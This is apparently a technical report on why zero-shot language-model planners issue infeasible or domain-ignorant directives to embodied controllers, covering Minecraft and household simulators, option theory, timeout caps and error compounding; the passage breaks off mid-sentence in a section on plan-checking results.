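# Infeasible and Domain-Ignorant Directives from Zero-Shot Language-Model Planners, and the Controller Timeouts They Cause

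## How a language-model planner directs a controller

An embodied agent is a program that acts through a body, such as a robot arm in a kitchen or a character in a video game. Many of these agents split the work between a planner and a controller. The planner, a language model or a vision-language model (one that also takes in images), turns a task into a series of short instructions such as "mine iron ore". The controller turns each instruction into motor commands or key presses. Researchers call the planner's instructions subgoals, skills or commands, and this report uses *directive* for all of them.

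*Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for separating the planner from the controller. Pretrained vision-language models write good high-level plans but struggle to produce a fast, reliable stream of movements. Trained controllers move well but are hard to steer with open-ended instructions.

A planner with no training in the environment sometimes issues directives that break the environment's rules or call for an object that isn't there. Many controllers cannot reject such a directive, so they keep acting until a time limit stops them.

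### From observation to action

*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic loop. For a task T, the planner writes directives g₁, …, g_K. At each time step t, the controller takes the current state s_t and the directive in force, g_k, and draws an action a_t from a policy π(a_t | s_t, g_k), which gives every possible action a probability. A step in Minecraft lasts a twentieth of a second, so a single directive can stay in force for hundreds or thousands of steps.

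The system needs a component that detects when the controller has finished. In Wang and colleagues' Minecraft agent, a success detector does this by checking the inventory. After the instruction "mine three logs", it checks until three logs appear. If the controller fails, another component describes the inventory and surroundings in text. The language model uses this description to explain what went wrong, then writes a new plan, a step known as replanning.

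*Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent called XENON that receives only one piece of feedback on each directive, whether it succeeded or failed. A report of failure doesn't identify the cause. The directive may have broken a rule of the game, the character may have lacked a material, or the controller may have steered the character into a lake.

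*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) describes a Minecraft planner that is hand-written code rather than a language model. It starts from the diamond, works backward through the recipes, and picks the first requirement that the current inventory doesn't meet. Barring bugs, it will never pick an iron pickaxe before there is iron, because the recipes are in its code. A language model has to get the recipes from its training text or its prompt.

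### The diamond task

In Minecraft a player gathers blocks, turns them into tools, and uses the tools to gather harder blocks. Obtaining a diamond from an empty inventory is a common test of planning because each pickaxe unlocks the material for the next. Lee and colleagues print a human-written plan with these requirements:

1. Chop 7 logs and cut them into 21 planks.
2. Make 6 sticks and a crafting table from the planks.
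3. Make a wooden pickaxe, the minimum tool for mining stone.
4. Mine 11 cobblestone. Eight go into a furnace and three into a stone pickaxe, the minimum tool for iron ore.
5. Mine 3 iron ore and smelt them in the furnace into 3 iron ingots.
6. Combine the ingots with 2 sticks into an iron pickaxe, the minimum tool for diamond.
7. Dig deep and mine the diamond.

The quantities in a plan matter as much as the order of its steps. A plan can name every item correctly and still fail because it is one ingot short. People make this mistake too. The same printed plan lists three ingots among its requirements and then tells the agent to smelt two.

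### Four kinds of controller

The simplest controller is a set of scripted skills, which are functions that a programmer wrote in advance. Mineflayer, a JavaScript library for controlling a Minecraft character, offers functions such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI*, a survey by Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), describes similar lists of skills that robots use for grasping and moving. The planner calls a scripted skill by giving its function name and arguments. The skill can return "cannot do" if the programmer wrote a check for the problem, such as a missing ingredient. Without such a check, it may keep running. *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of deception among agents in a Minecraft game, aborts every Mineflayer program after 30 seconds because a path blocked by terrain could otherwise hold up the game indefinitely.

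A goal-conditioned policy is a neural network trained to pursue a range of goals. Wang and colleagues used imitation learning to train one with 262 goals. It takes in the camera image, the character's position and viewing angle, the types of the surrounding blocks, and a goal, and it outputs one of 42 actions, none of which signals that the goal can't be done. Their list of goals includes "mine 1 diamond with stone pickaxe", which the game's rules don't allow. In testing they gave this goal 12,000 steps, the same limit as for mining a diamond with an iron pickaxe. Other goal-conditioned policies accept free text. A planner can send STEVE-1, which Lee and colleagues use, any short written prompt, including one very unlike anything in its training.

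Tang and colleagues use a language-conditioned world-model policy as the controller. A world model is a network that predicts what the agent will observe next and what reward it will receive, and the policy trains on those predictions. The controller takes images and a written instruction as input, and outputs an action and the probability that it has completed the instruction. A high probability triggers a request to the planner for the next instruction. A low probability indicates that the instruction is unfinished, but not whether it is nearly complete or impossible.

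The controller's training offers no obvious way to learn which directives are infeasible. Tang and colleagues recorded the controller's behaviour and had a vision-language model label each stretch with an instruction that would have produced it. Apart from labelling errors, every instruction in the training data therefore describes something the controller had already done. The planner has to replace an infeasible directive, and its prompt lets it issue a new one early if it judges that the plan needs revision.

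Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take images and a written instruction as input and output robot actions. Liang and colleagues treat them as an alternative to the two-part design because a single network can turn an instruction into movement, but a VLA can also serve as the controller under a separate planner. In their survey, the outputs are joint angles, torques, wheel velocities and simple movements such as "rotate wrist". A developer who also wants a signal that an instruction cannot be carried out has to add an output for it or attach a separate monitor.

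A fifth option is to make the controller a language model too. *CoEx* (2025) prompts a language model to work on a directive and return control when it has completed the directive, judges it unachievable, or exceeds a set number of steps. This controller can explicitly report that a directive is unachievable, though it may misjudge an achievable directive as unachievable or the reverse.

### What "zero-shot" means

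For planners, "zero-shot" usually means that nobody trained the model's weights on the environment, though the prompt may still contain a lot of help, such as worked examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, uses the term more strictly, for prompts that contain an instruction and no worked examples. It calls a prompt with one example one-shot and a prompt with several, typically 10 to 100, few-shot. The term was already ambiguous then, according to a footnote in the paper, because people had also applied it to methods that put demonstrations in the prompt without changing the weights.

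Wang and colleagues use "zero-shot" in the looser sense, as they say in a footnote, in line with the 2022 study that introduced language models as zero-shot planners. Their prompts contain examples, including one written to teach the model how to explain failures, which states that mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe. A planner that gets iron ore wrong after being given that rule has made a different kind of mistake from one given only the words "obtain a diamond". Even the second planner was very likely trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, since it is one of the most popular games in the world. Readers therefore can't infer much from the label "zero-shot" alone about which rules a planner had available.

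### How a directive goes wrong

| Kind of bad directive | Minecraft example | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable: the software cannot turn the text into a command | "Get set for the caves", to a controller that accepts only mine, craft and smelt | "Make the kitchen nice", to a robot that accepts only find, pick up and put down |
| Domain-ignorant: it breaks a rule of the environment and would fail in any state where the planner is likely to issue it | "Smelt a wooden pickaxe" | "Heat the soup in the fridge" |
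| Contextually infeasible: it is possible in general but not in the present state | "Craft a stone pickaxe", with sticks and a crafting table but no cobblestone | "Fetch the vacuum cleaner", in a home without one |
| Beyond-skill: the environment permits it but this controller cannot do it | "Build a bridge over the lava", to a controller that has learned only to mine, hunt and craft | "Jump onto the table to grab a cup", to a robot on wheels |

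The smelting and cobblestone examples come from prompts that Lee and colleagues print. The vacuum cleaner and jump examples come from the survey by Liang and colleagues.

In practice, the kinds of faulty directive can be hard to tell apart. For example, a planner might send "mine iron ore" while the character holds only a wooden pickaxe. If the plan never included a stone pickaxe, the planner left out a domain rule. If the plan included one but the controller failed to make it, the planner accounted for the rule and the directive is contextually infeasible. The directive reads the same in both cases, so anyone classifying failures needs the whole plan, and preferably the inventory too.

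Software between the planner and controller can also change the kind of directive that reaches the controller. When a directive doesn't follow the expected format, Wang and colleagues' agent substitutes the skill with the most similar wording. This turns an unparseable directive into a valid command for something the planner may not have meant. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), an audit of Minecraft agents that learn from experience, documents a cruder filter. It drops directives that contain "open", "place" or "access" and rewrites "punch", "collect" and "gather" as "chop". The filter therefore drops "place the crafting table", a sensible step, and changes "collect cobblestone" to "chop cobblestone".

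Beyond-skill directives are the only kind whose feasibility depends on the controller. A better controller might be able to follow them, but a directive to smelt a wooden pickaxe is impossible for any controller.

### Four things called a timeout

A directive timeout occurs when the controller uses up the steps or seconds allotted to one directive and the system stops it. Systems set these limits differently. One agent in *MC-EvoBench* moves to the next directive every 120 steps, about six seconds of play, and leaves the last one in force for the remaining time. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a testbed built on video games, gives the controller at most 5 steps per attempt and allows three failed attempts at each intermediate directive, out of 75 steps for the whole task. One hopeless directive can therefore use a fifth of the budget. A timeout doesn't prove that the directive was bad, since a sound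 directive can also time out when the ore it calls for is far away or the controller performs poorly.

The time a bad directive wastes depends on the action it calls for. In the set-up that Lee and colleagues use with STEVE-1, crafting and smelting are single commands that succeed if the character has the ingredients and otherwise fail, so "craft an iron pickaxe" wastes almost no time when the character has no iron. A directive such as "mine iron ore" instead goes to the learned controller, which can dig for minutes with the wrong tool.

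A stall detector checks for lack of progress. In XENON, if the character hasn't obtained the target item within a set interval, a language model captions the current image and decides whether to substitute a temporary directive such as "get out of the water". The model receives the caption, the directive and the name of the item, but no inventory list. In one of the worked examples in its prompt, a player is digging down a stone tunnel for iron ore, and the answer given is that no help is needed. That answer is reasonable if the player has a stone pickaxe, but the caption would be much the same if the player didn't have one.

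The episode limit is the total number of steps allowed for the task, and it varies widely even for the same goal. For the diamond task, Wang and colleagues allow 12,000 steps (ten minutes of play), Tang and colleagues 18,000, and Lee and colleagues 36,000. A bad directive that wastes 3,000 steps uses a quarter of the 12,000-step limit but a twelfth of the 36,000-step limit. When an episode ends this way, it is impossible to tell from the limit alone which directive was responsible.

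In the fourth meaning, the planner misses a deadline because a large model takes too long to answer, regardless of the directive's quality. Tang and colleagues describe two ways to handle the wait. In the blocking version, the controller does nothing until the next directive arrives. In the asynchronous version, it keeps following the old directive while the planner works. This avoids the pause, but the new directive may be stale, meaning that it is based on an out-of-date observation.

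### The environments

Six environments supply most of the evidence:

- VirtualHome is a simulated home where an agent runs short programs made of steps such as "walk to the fridge" and "open the fridge".
- ALFWorld pairs a text game with a visual simulation of household tasks, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet.
- Minecraft is the full three-dimensional game. Researchers often make ore easier to find, as Lee and colleagues do in their STEVE-1 experiments, so success rates from different papers rarely compare directly.
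- MC-TextWorld keeps Minecraft's recipes and mining rules and drops the landscape: with the right tool and a valid command, mining succeeds at once.
- Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game, seen from above, with 22 achievements to unlock.
- LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects according to written instructions.

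## A formal account of infeasible directives and timeouts

### Preconditions and effects

Classical planning is the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions using an explicit model of what each action needs and what it changes. Much of its notation descends from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, use a version in which a state s is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action a has a list of preconditions, pre(a), a list of facts it makes true, add(a), and a list of facts it makes false, del(a). The action is applicable in s only if s contains every fact in pre(a). The new state is then the old one plus the added facts and minus the deleted ones:

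s′ = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a)

For "craft a stone pickaxe", the preconditions are three cobblestone, two sticks and a crafting table within reach. The action adds a stone pickaxe and deletes the cobblestone and sticks. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state left by the earlier actions and the final state satisfies the goal, so one unmet precondition makes the whole plan invalid.

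The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for writing such models, uses a domain file to list the actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file to list the objects present, the starting state and the goal. A domain-ignorant directive corresponds to an error in the domain file, such as omitting which pickaxe iron ore requires. A contextually infeasible directive corresponds to an error in the problem file, or to a mistake in tracking how the state has changed since the start. A beyond-skill directive doesn't correspond to an error in either file, because neither describes the controller.

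In STRIPS, an action cannot be executed unless its preconditions hold. In a game, a character can still attempt such an action. For example, a character with a wooden pickaxe can swing at iron ore until the block breaks, but the block drops nothing. Because the unmet precondition prevents only the result, the controller can keep trying until the system stops it.

### Controller skills as options

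A STRIPS action is a single step, whereas a directive to a learned controller can take hundreds. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has a concept that fits better. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π, the policy, gives the probability of each low-level action.
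- β, the termination condition, gives the probability that the option stops in each state it reaches.

One of their examples is an option for opening a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The option ends when the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states in which there is a door.

Issuing a directive amounts to starting an option, and an infeasible directive starts one from a state outside I. In the original theory, this need not do much harm. Sutton and colleagues consider it natural to assume that an option can continue only in states where it could also have started, so it terminates (β = 1) everywhere outside I. They suggest this design for a robot that docks with its battery charger, where the option ends when the robot has docked or the charger is out of sight. If the robot were directed to dock while the charger was out of sight, the option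 would end almost at once.

Many later systems dropped the assumption. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of this field, note that researchers often let every option start in every state. The Minecraft agent of Wang and colleagues works the same way in practice. Its controller accepts any of its goals at any time, and the success detector looks only for the target item. So β is 1 when the item is in the inventory and 0 otherwise. After n steps, the chance that an option is still running is

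(1 − β(s₁)) × (1 − β(s₂)) × … × (1 − β(sₙ))

If the character has a wooden pickaxe and cannot get a better one, β is 0 in every state it can reach. The product is then 1 for every n, so only a timeout can end the option.

Whether a Markov option stops depends only on the current state, which doesn't include how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues point out that a Markov option therefore can't have a timeout, so they also allow semi-Markov options, which can depend on everything that has happened since the option began. Klissarov and colleagues mention a memoryless alternative, stopping with probability 1/H at every step. This gives the same average duration as a fixed limit of H steps, but it would be a poor substitute here. With H = 600, it would cut off about 39% of sound directives before their 300th step and let about 14% of hopeless ones run past 1,200 steps.

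The planner usually picks an option and can't choose another until that option ends, an arrangement Klissarov and colleagues describe as call-and-return. Sutton and colleagues also studied agents that interrupt an option when switching looks better than continuing. Interrupting this way requires an estimate of how much continuing is worth, which a language model that only writes directives doesn't provide.

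*Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022) defines an option's precondition as the probability that the current state belongs to the option's initiation set. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (2015) gives a corresponding test for a whole plan, which requires every state in which one option can leave the agent to be in the next option's initiation set.

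*Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2023) defines the initiation set as the states from which the policy reaches its goal within a fixed number of steps, with a probability above some threshold. Under this definition, feasibility depends on both the controller and the step limit. Wang and colleagues describe a character that needs wool for a bed when no sheep can be reached within three minutes (3,600 steps). "Kill a sheep" breaks no rule and the controller may be good at it, but the directive is infeasible from the character's position if the limit is below 3,600 steps.

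### Why a text predictor issues infeasible directives

Predicting text does not in itself prevent a model from learning preconditions. Núñez-Molina and colleagues show that if every token (the unit of text a model predicts) is an action, then predicting which tokens can come next is the same problem as knowing which actions are applicable. They trained transformers, the networks behind language models, on action sequences from five classical planning domains. Some learned the rules well enough that an ordinary planner could solve new problems using a model extracted from the transformer. But the training data included inapplicable actions, labelled as such.

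Ordinary writing rarely contains those labels. A person who writes "take the mug to the sink" leaves out walking to the mug, having a free hand and opening the cupboard, because any reader will fill them in. People also seldom write down attempts that failed because a precondition was missing. A model can learn from such text which steps people mention, and in what order, without learning everything that must be true before each step.

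A model that writes a plan in one go must also work out every change of state without observing the world. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that carries balls between rooms. The robot needs a charged battery to pick up any ball. Dropping a ball or picking up a heavy one drains the battery, and moving recharges it. Whether "pick up the ball" is applicable therefore depends on what the robot did just before, and the wording of the directive doesn't indicate this.

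Sarrof and colleagues prove that the structure of a domain affects whether a transformer trained on short plans can learn to check longer ones. For example, one action might add red balls to a bag and another might remove all of them. If the rules forbid adding red balls when the bag already has some, and forbid removing them when it has none, then counting the additions and removals is enough to tell whether the bag contains any, and transformers can learn to count in this way. If the rules allow redundant additions, the transformer has to find the last action that changed whether the bag contains red balls, and the theory predicts failure on longer plans in some domains of this kind. The theorems are about checking plans, and they don't cover models that write out intermediate states as they go.

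Keeping track of a state is hard for a language model even when it has the rules and the plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. When they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Models that reason before answering did far better, and GPT-5 carried out over 2,100 steps in a single turn. Errors in tracking state are therefore a less convincing explanation for infeasible directives from a recent reasoning planner than for those from the planners of 2022 and 2023, although tracking state better doesn't give a planner a rule it lacks.

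The planner usually has little information about the controller's limits either. In the robot system described in *Enhancing Robustness in Language-Driven Robotics* (Garrabé, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024), the planning model receives the user's instruction and writes simple steps, and a separate model turns those steps into code. The second model receives each skill's name and an example of its use, but these don't show where the skill stops working. For a learned controller, nobody may have written down those limits, and the usual way to find them is to run the skill from many states and record the outcomes.

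### Mischaracterised and missing subgoals

Garrabé and colleagues compare a planner's subgoals with a correct series in which a single skill is enough to get from each subgoal to the next. They identify two common kinds of mismatch.

A subgoal is mischaracterised when a state can satisfy the planner's wording without satisfying the true subgoal. In one task, a robot arm has to plug in a charger, which it can do only if it holds the charger by the plug. The instruction "grasp the charger" permits other grips. If the arm grasps another part, the step still counts as done, but the robot is outside the initiation set of the next skill.

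A subgoal is missing when the plan makes sense to a person but one of its steps takes more than one skill. For example, if the step is "Pick up the mug" and the robot is on the other side of the room, it has to move first because the grasping skill can't start from there.

Feedback repairs a missing subgoal more easily than a mischaracterised one. Garrabé and colleagues first run each piece of code in a simple simulation with rules such as "the robot must be where the object is". If a grasp fails in simulation, the model that writes the code gets a message and can add the missing movement. A mischaracterised subgoal produces no message at the time, because the step appears to have worked. To prevent this error, Garrabé and colleagues have a language model describe the expected outcome of every step before the robot begins.

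The same difference affects how to read a timeout. A missing subgoal tends to cause an immediate failure at the faulty step, whereas a mischaracterised one causes a latent failure, so the directive that times out may itself be sound. Suppose a Minecraft planner sends "mine cobblestone" without a number and the controller stops at three. That is enough for a stone pickaxe, but a furnace takes eight, so "craft a furnace" fails several directives later, and a log would show the failure under that directive.

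### How errors compound

Wang and colleagues count at least 13 subgoals that must be completed in the right order to obtain a diamond. If a planner gets each of 13 subgoals right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole plan is correct with probability p¹³. This is about 51% when p is 95% and about 25% when p is 90%.

Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

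H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a success rate of one half, a model with 95% accuracy per step can complete a task of 13 or 14 steps, and one with 99% accuracy can complete 69. Once accuracy is high, a small gain per step therefore greatly increases the length of task the model can complete. This result assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

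The 51% figure assumes that errors are independent. Without that assumption, an accuracy of 95% on each of 13 subgoals only guarantees that the chance of a flawless plan is between 35% and 95%. It is 95% if all the errors fall in the same few plans, and 35% if no plan contains more than one error, since 13 × 5% = 65% of plans would then contain an error.

Some evidence suggests that errors make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more mistakes they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Reasoning models did not show this effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in repeated runs of a tool-use benchmark. With model and task held constant, a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual sequence when the call before it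 had done so.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate as rising by about a tenth of a percentage point with each reasoning step. A model that started at 1% would get through 50 steps without error about 16% of the time, compared with 61% if the rate stayed at 1%.

Other results point the opposite way. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 tasks that share one changing state. In each task, the model sends requests to a simulated web service, for instance to renew an expired access token and then fetch a reading. Multiplying the success rates on the separate tasks predicted that 41% of the 20-task chains would succeed, but 74% did. These figures exclude chains from two families that contained most of the cases no model could pass. Wan, Nourian and colleagues suggest that the gap arises partly because a model that copes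 with the early tasks in a given setting tends to cope with the later ones, and partly because chains are graded more leniently, with checks on only the last task and the earlier steps on which the result depends.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) suggests that long outputs can also stay accurate because errors concentrate at a few key decisions. This seems plausible for the diamond plan. Planks come from logs in any account of the game, but the minimum pickaxe for each ore is easier to get wrong. If 4 of the 13 subgoals carry a 10% risk and the rest carry almost none, the chance of a flawless plan is about 66%, compared with 25% if all 13 carry that risk.

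All these figures describe plans or runs without repair. An agent that notices a failure and replans can make mistakes and still finish. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple model in which an agent moves between clean, contaminated and failed states, and finds that long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects its errors and recovers. An embodied agent also has to recover before time runs out.

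### A time budget

In a hypothetical example, a task needs six directives, and the controller completes any feasible one in exactly 300 steps. The episode limit is 3,000 steps, and each directive times out after 600. The six directives take 1,800 steps, which leaves 1,200, enough for two timeouts. With a third, the episode reaches its limit before the task is complete.

Suppose each directive the planner issues, including each replacement after a timeout, is infeasible with probability q, independently of the rest. The run succeeds if at most two infeasible directives turn up before the sixth feasible one:

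P = (1 − q)⁶ × (1 + 6q + 21q²)

The 6 is the number of places where one infeasible directive can fall, and the 21 is the number of ways to place two. The run succeeds about 80% of the time with q = 0.2 and about 32% with q = 0.4, so doubling the error rate more than triples the failure rate.

This assumes that retries are independent. If the planner instead has a rule wrong and makes the same error on every retry, a run with even one such error never recovers, so the chance of success is (1 − q)⁶, about 26% for q = 0.2. Real planners can come close to this case. Lee and colleagues found that a language model often repeated a mistake about Minecraft's requirements after they told it that the attempt had failed.

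Changing the cap changes the number of affordable timeouts:

| Cap (steps) | Affordable timeouts | Success, q = 0.2 | Success, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 58% | 16% |
| 600 | 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 400 | 3 | 91% | 48% |
| 300 | 4 | 97% | 63% |

A shorter cap doesn't help the planner that repeats its error, and that planner stays at 26% in every row. A shorter cap would also make little difference if all the infeasible directives were crafting commands that fail at once. The example leaves out the damage a bad directive can do. A character that breaks the only nearby iron ore with a wooden pickaxe loses the ore as well as the 600 steps.

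### Choosing the time cap

The best cap in the table is 300 steps, exactly as long as a feasible directive takes. In practice, the time a directive takes varies. A tree may be two steps away or two hundred, so a cap that stops infeasible directives early will also stop some feasible ones that were about to succeed.

Let r be the share of issued directives that are feasible, and F(t) the share of feasible ones that the controller has finished by step t. At step t, the unfinished directives consist of a share r(1 − F) that are feasible and slow, and a share 1 − r that are infeasible. The chance that an unfinished directive is feasible is therefore

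r(1 − F) / (r(1 − F) + 1 − r)

With r = 0.8, the chance that a directive still running is feasible starts at 80%. It falls to 67% when half of the feasible directives have finished, and to about 17% when 95% have.

The right cap depends on the planner as well as on the controller. If r is 0.95, a directive still unfinished at the same point has a 49% chance of being feasible, so giving up is much more likely to abandon a feasible directive. Suppose, again for illustration, that extending the cap from 600 to 1,200 steps raises F from 95% to 99%. Among 1,000 directives with r = 0.8, the extension lets 32 more feasible ones finish and uses 120,000 more steps on the 200 infeasible ones. That is 3,750 wasted steps for each additional directive completed, more than a whole episode in the example above. With r = 0.95, the figure falls to about 790.

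A single cap for all directives is a compromise too, because F rises much faster for "chop a log" than for "mine a diamond". Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict how many steps each goal will take from the current state, and their agent uses the predictions to choose the nearest of several goals. A designer could also use them to set a separate cap for each directive. But the network learned only from recordings in which the goal was achieved, so it estimates F, provides no information about r, and would predict a finite time even for an impossible goal.

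Giving up too early does lasting harm if the system remembers the failure. Bagaria and colleagues describe this problem in agents that learn from experience each option's initiation set, the states from which it can start. When an option fails from some state, the agent excludes that state, never practises there again, and so never discovers that its improved policy would now succeed. Their agents therefore let each new option start anywhere until it has succeeded five times, and later keep including states where practice seems likely to help. Similarly, an agent that records every timed-out directive as infeasible could keep rejecting directives that its controller has since become able to carry out.

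### What a failure signal leaves open

A directive succeeds only if the planner has the requirements right, the planner has chosen the right action (for example, smelting an ingot rather than crafting it), and the controller carries out the directive. These three conditions can hold or fail in eight combinations. A report of success means that all three held, but a report of failure leaves the other seven combinations possible.

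Repeating a failed directive helps distinguish a wrong directive from bad luck. Suppose a planner has the requirements wrong 10% of the time and the action wrong 10% of the time, independently, and the controller fails by bad luck on 30% of attempts at a valid directive. After one failure, the chance that the directive was wrong is about 44%. After three failures of the same directive, it is about 90%. But a wrong requirement and a wrong action remain equally likely, because both fail every time. A controller that can never perform the skill would produce the same repeated failures. Under the caps in the earlier example, three timeouts would use 1,800 of the 3,000 steps.

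To tell the remaining causes apart, an agent has to change one thing at a time or get more information. Lee and colleagues' XENON changes one thing at a time, trying the other possible actions for an item before it revises the item's requirements. Wang and colleagues have the agent get more information, arguing that a language model often can't correct a plan when it is told only whether a subgoal was completed.

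The same ambiguity limits formal analysis, because the timeout rate alone doesn't determine the planner and controller success rates that the formulas need. Suppose 24% of an agent's directives time out. The planner may issue feasible directives 80% of the time to a controller that finishes 95% of them within the cap, or every directive may be feasible and the controller may finish only 76% of them. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to check the directives against the rules of the environment or give the controller directives known to be feasible.

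## Written plans run through rule-checking simulators

Researchers can check a planner's directives against an environment's rules without a controller. The model writes a complete plan, and a program executes it line by line in a simplified world. At each line, the program checks whether the action's preconditions hold, records a violation if they don't, and tracks how the state changes. No robot or game character moves and no clock runs, so clumsy movement and short time limits can't cause failures.

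Some checkers stop at the first violation, so they never find a plan's later mistakes. Others record the violation and continue, like the one described in *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026). In the paper's example of packing a gift basket, a plan that puts a candle into the basket without first opening the basket can still end with part of the goal satisfied, so a test that checked only the final state could miss the mistake.

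### Plausible plans that would not run

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind in VirtualHome. They gave GPT-3 and Codex, a related model trained on code, one worked example and the name of a household task such as "make breakfast", but no description of the home. The test covered 88 tasks in seven simulated homes, and ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task.

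On average, the judges accepted 78% of the plans from the largest GPT-3 model and 70% of the plans that people had written using VirtualHome's fixed set of actions. But only 8% of the GPT-3 plans could run.

Much of this gap came from wording. A plan counts as executable only if the simulator can parse every line and every precondition holds. "Microwave the chocolate milk" fails because the simulator has no such action or object, and "open TV" fails because the permitted action is "switch on TV". The score doesn't distinguish these parsing failures from a failed precondition, such as taking milk out of a closed fridge.

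To fix the wording, Huang and colleagues listed all 47,522 permitted steps. A second language model converted each one, and each phrase the planner wrote, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The system then chose a permitted step close in meaning to a phrase to which the planner gave a high probability. It added that step to the prompt before the planner wrote the next line, so that later steps would follow from a permitted action. The system also picked the worked example that most resembled the task.

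With translation into permitted steps, a matched example and step-by-step correction, the share of executable plans rose from 18% to 79% for Codex and from 8% to 73% for the largest GPT-3. Translation mattered most. Without it, the Codex figure fell to 31%, compared with 51% without the matched example and 55% without the step-by-step correction. The procedure doesn't check preconditions, so a large part of the original failure can't have come from ignorance of the rules.

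The judges accepted the translated plans less often, with the rate falling from 65% to 55% for Codex and from 78% to 66% for GPT-3. Some instructions, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", have no single permitted equivalent. The translation procedure also ended some plans too early because no permitted step was close enough.

Executability alone is a poor measure of planning. GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, reached 39% executability, mostly by ignoring the task and repeating the worked example. Human judgement can also fail because, as Huang and colleagues note, people may overlook a missing common-sense step and so approve the plan.

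### Which rules plans break

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, separated these kinds of error. They tested 18 models in VirtualHome and in BEHAVIOR, another household simulator with longer tasks. Each model received the relevant objects and their starting states, the goal, and the vocabulary of actions. The checker first looked for grammar errors, such as invented object names. It then put any action that couldn't run into one of four categories, testing for them in this order:

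1. An affordance error is an action that the object doesn't allow, such as opening a shelf.
2. An additional step has an effect that already holds, such as switching on a light that is on.
3. A missing step leaves the action with a precondition that has never held. For example, the plan releases a book that the agent never grasped.
4. A wrong order means that the precondition held earlier but no longer does. For example, the agent puts the book on the table and then tries to release it.

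The results for four of the models on the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks were:

| Model | Executable plans | Missing step | Wrong order | Affordance error | Additional step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91% | 6% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 25% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 36% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 38% | 15% | 3% | 6% |

Some rows add up to more than 100%, apparently because a plan with a redundant step didn't always count as a failure. Execution usually ended at the first impossible action, so the table gives little information about how many further mistakes a plan contained.

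Affordance errors, the clearest examples of domain-ignorant directives, were rare. Missing steps were far more common. Models left out opening a container before taking something from it, or standing up before doing something else. The "missing step" label doesn't identify the cause of the error. The model may have lacked the rule that the container had to be open, or it may have failed to track that the container was closed.

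In another test from the same study, Li and colleagues asked the models to write out the preconditions and effects of each action. They scored the answers with F1, which falls when a model omits correct conditions or adds wrong ones. In BEHAVIOR, o1-preview scored about 70% and GPT-4o about 61%. The models tended to leave out preconditions about an object's state, which fits the missing steps in their plans. But the scoring compares the form of the answers with rules written by experts, so a low score doesn't always mean a useless rule. With o1-preview's rules, a classical planner still found a plan for 89% of the BEHAVIOR tasks, though Li and colleagues warn that such plans may not work in the real environment.

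The models' answers also showed signs of missing details that people leave unsaid in ordinary writing. People say "put the chicken on the table" and assume the plate. For the task "serve a meal", every model gave the goal as a chicken on the table, but the simulator required a chicken on a plate.

Li and colleagues also tested a version of the planner-controller split in which the model wrote a series of intermediate states and a search program found the actions between them. Although the models had fewer details to write, o1-preview's share of executable plans in BEHAVIOR fell from 91% to 62% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 69% to 44%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, at 55%. Missing steps were again the most common error. The search allowed only a limited number of actions per subgoal, so some of these errors may resemble the missing subgoals that Garrabé and colleagues describe, where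 one step of a plan needs more than one skill.

The ranking of models also depends on the simulator. In VirtualHome, 72.5% of o1-preview's action plans were executable, compared with 81.3% of GPT-4o's. About 18% of the o1-preview plans failed because they didn't follow the format or used names that aren't in the simulator. A reader who saw only the overall rate could mistake these errors for a weaker grasp of household rules.

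Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp (2024), in *NL2Plan*, give the particular fault in each failed plan. They described a domain and a task to GPT-4 in ordinary language and told it to think step by step. It solved 2 of 15 tasks. Two more plans were questionable, including one that put a mug on a closed cabinet. Most of the other 11 broke a rule of the domain:

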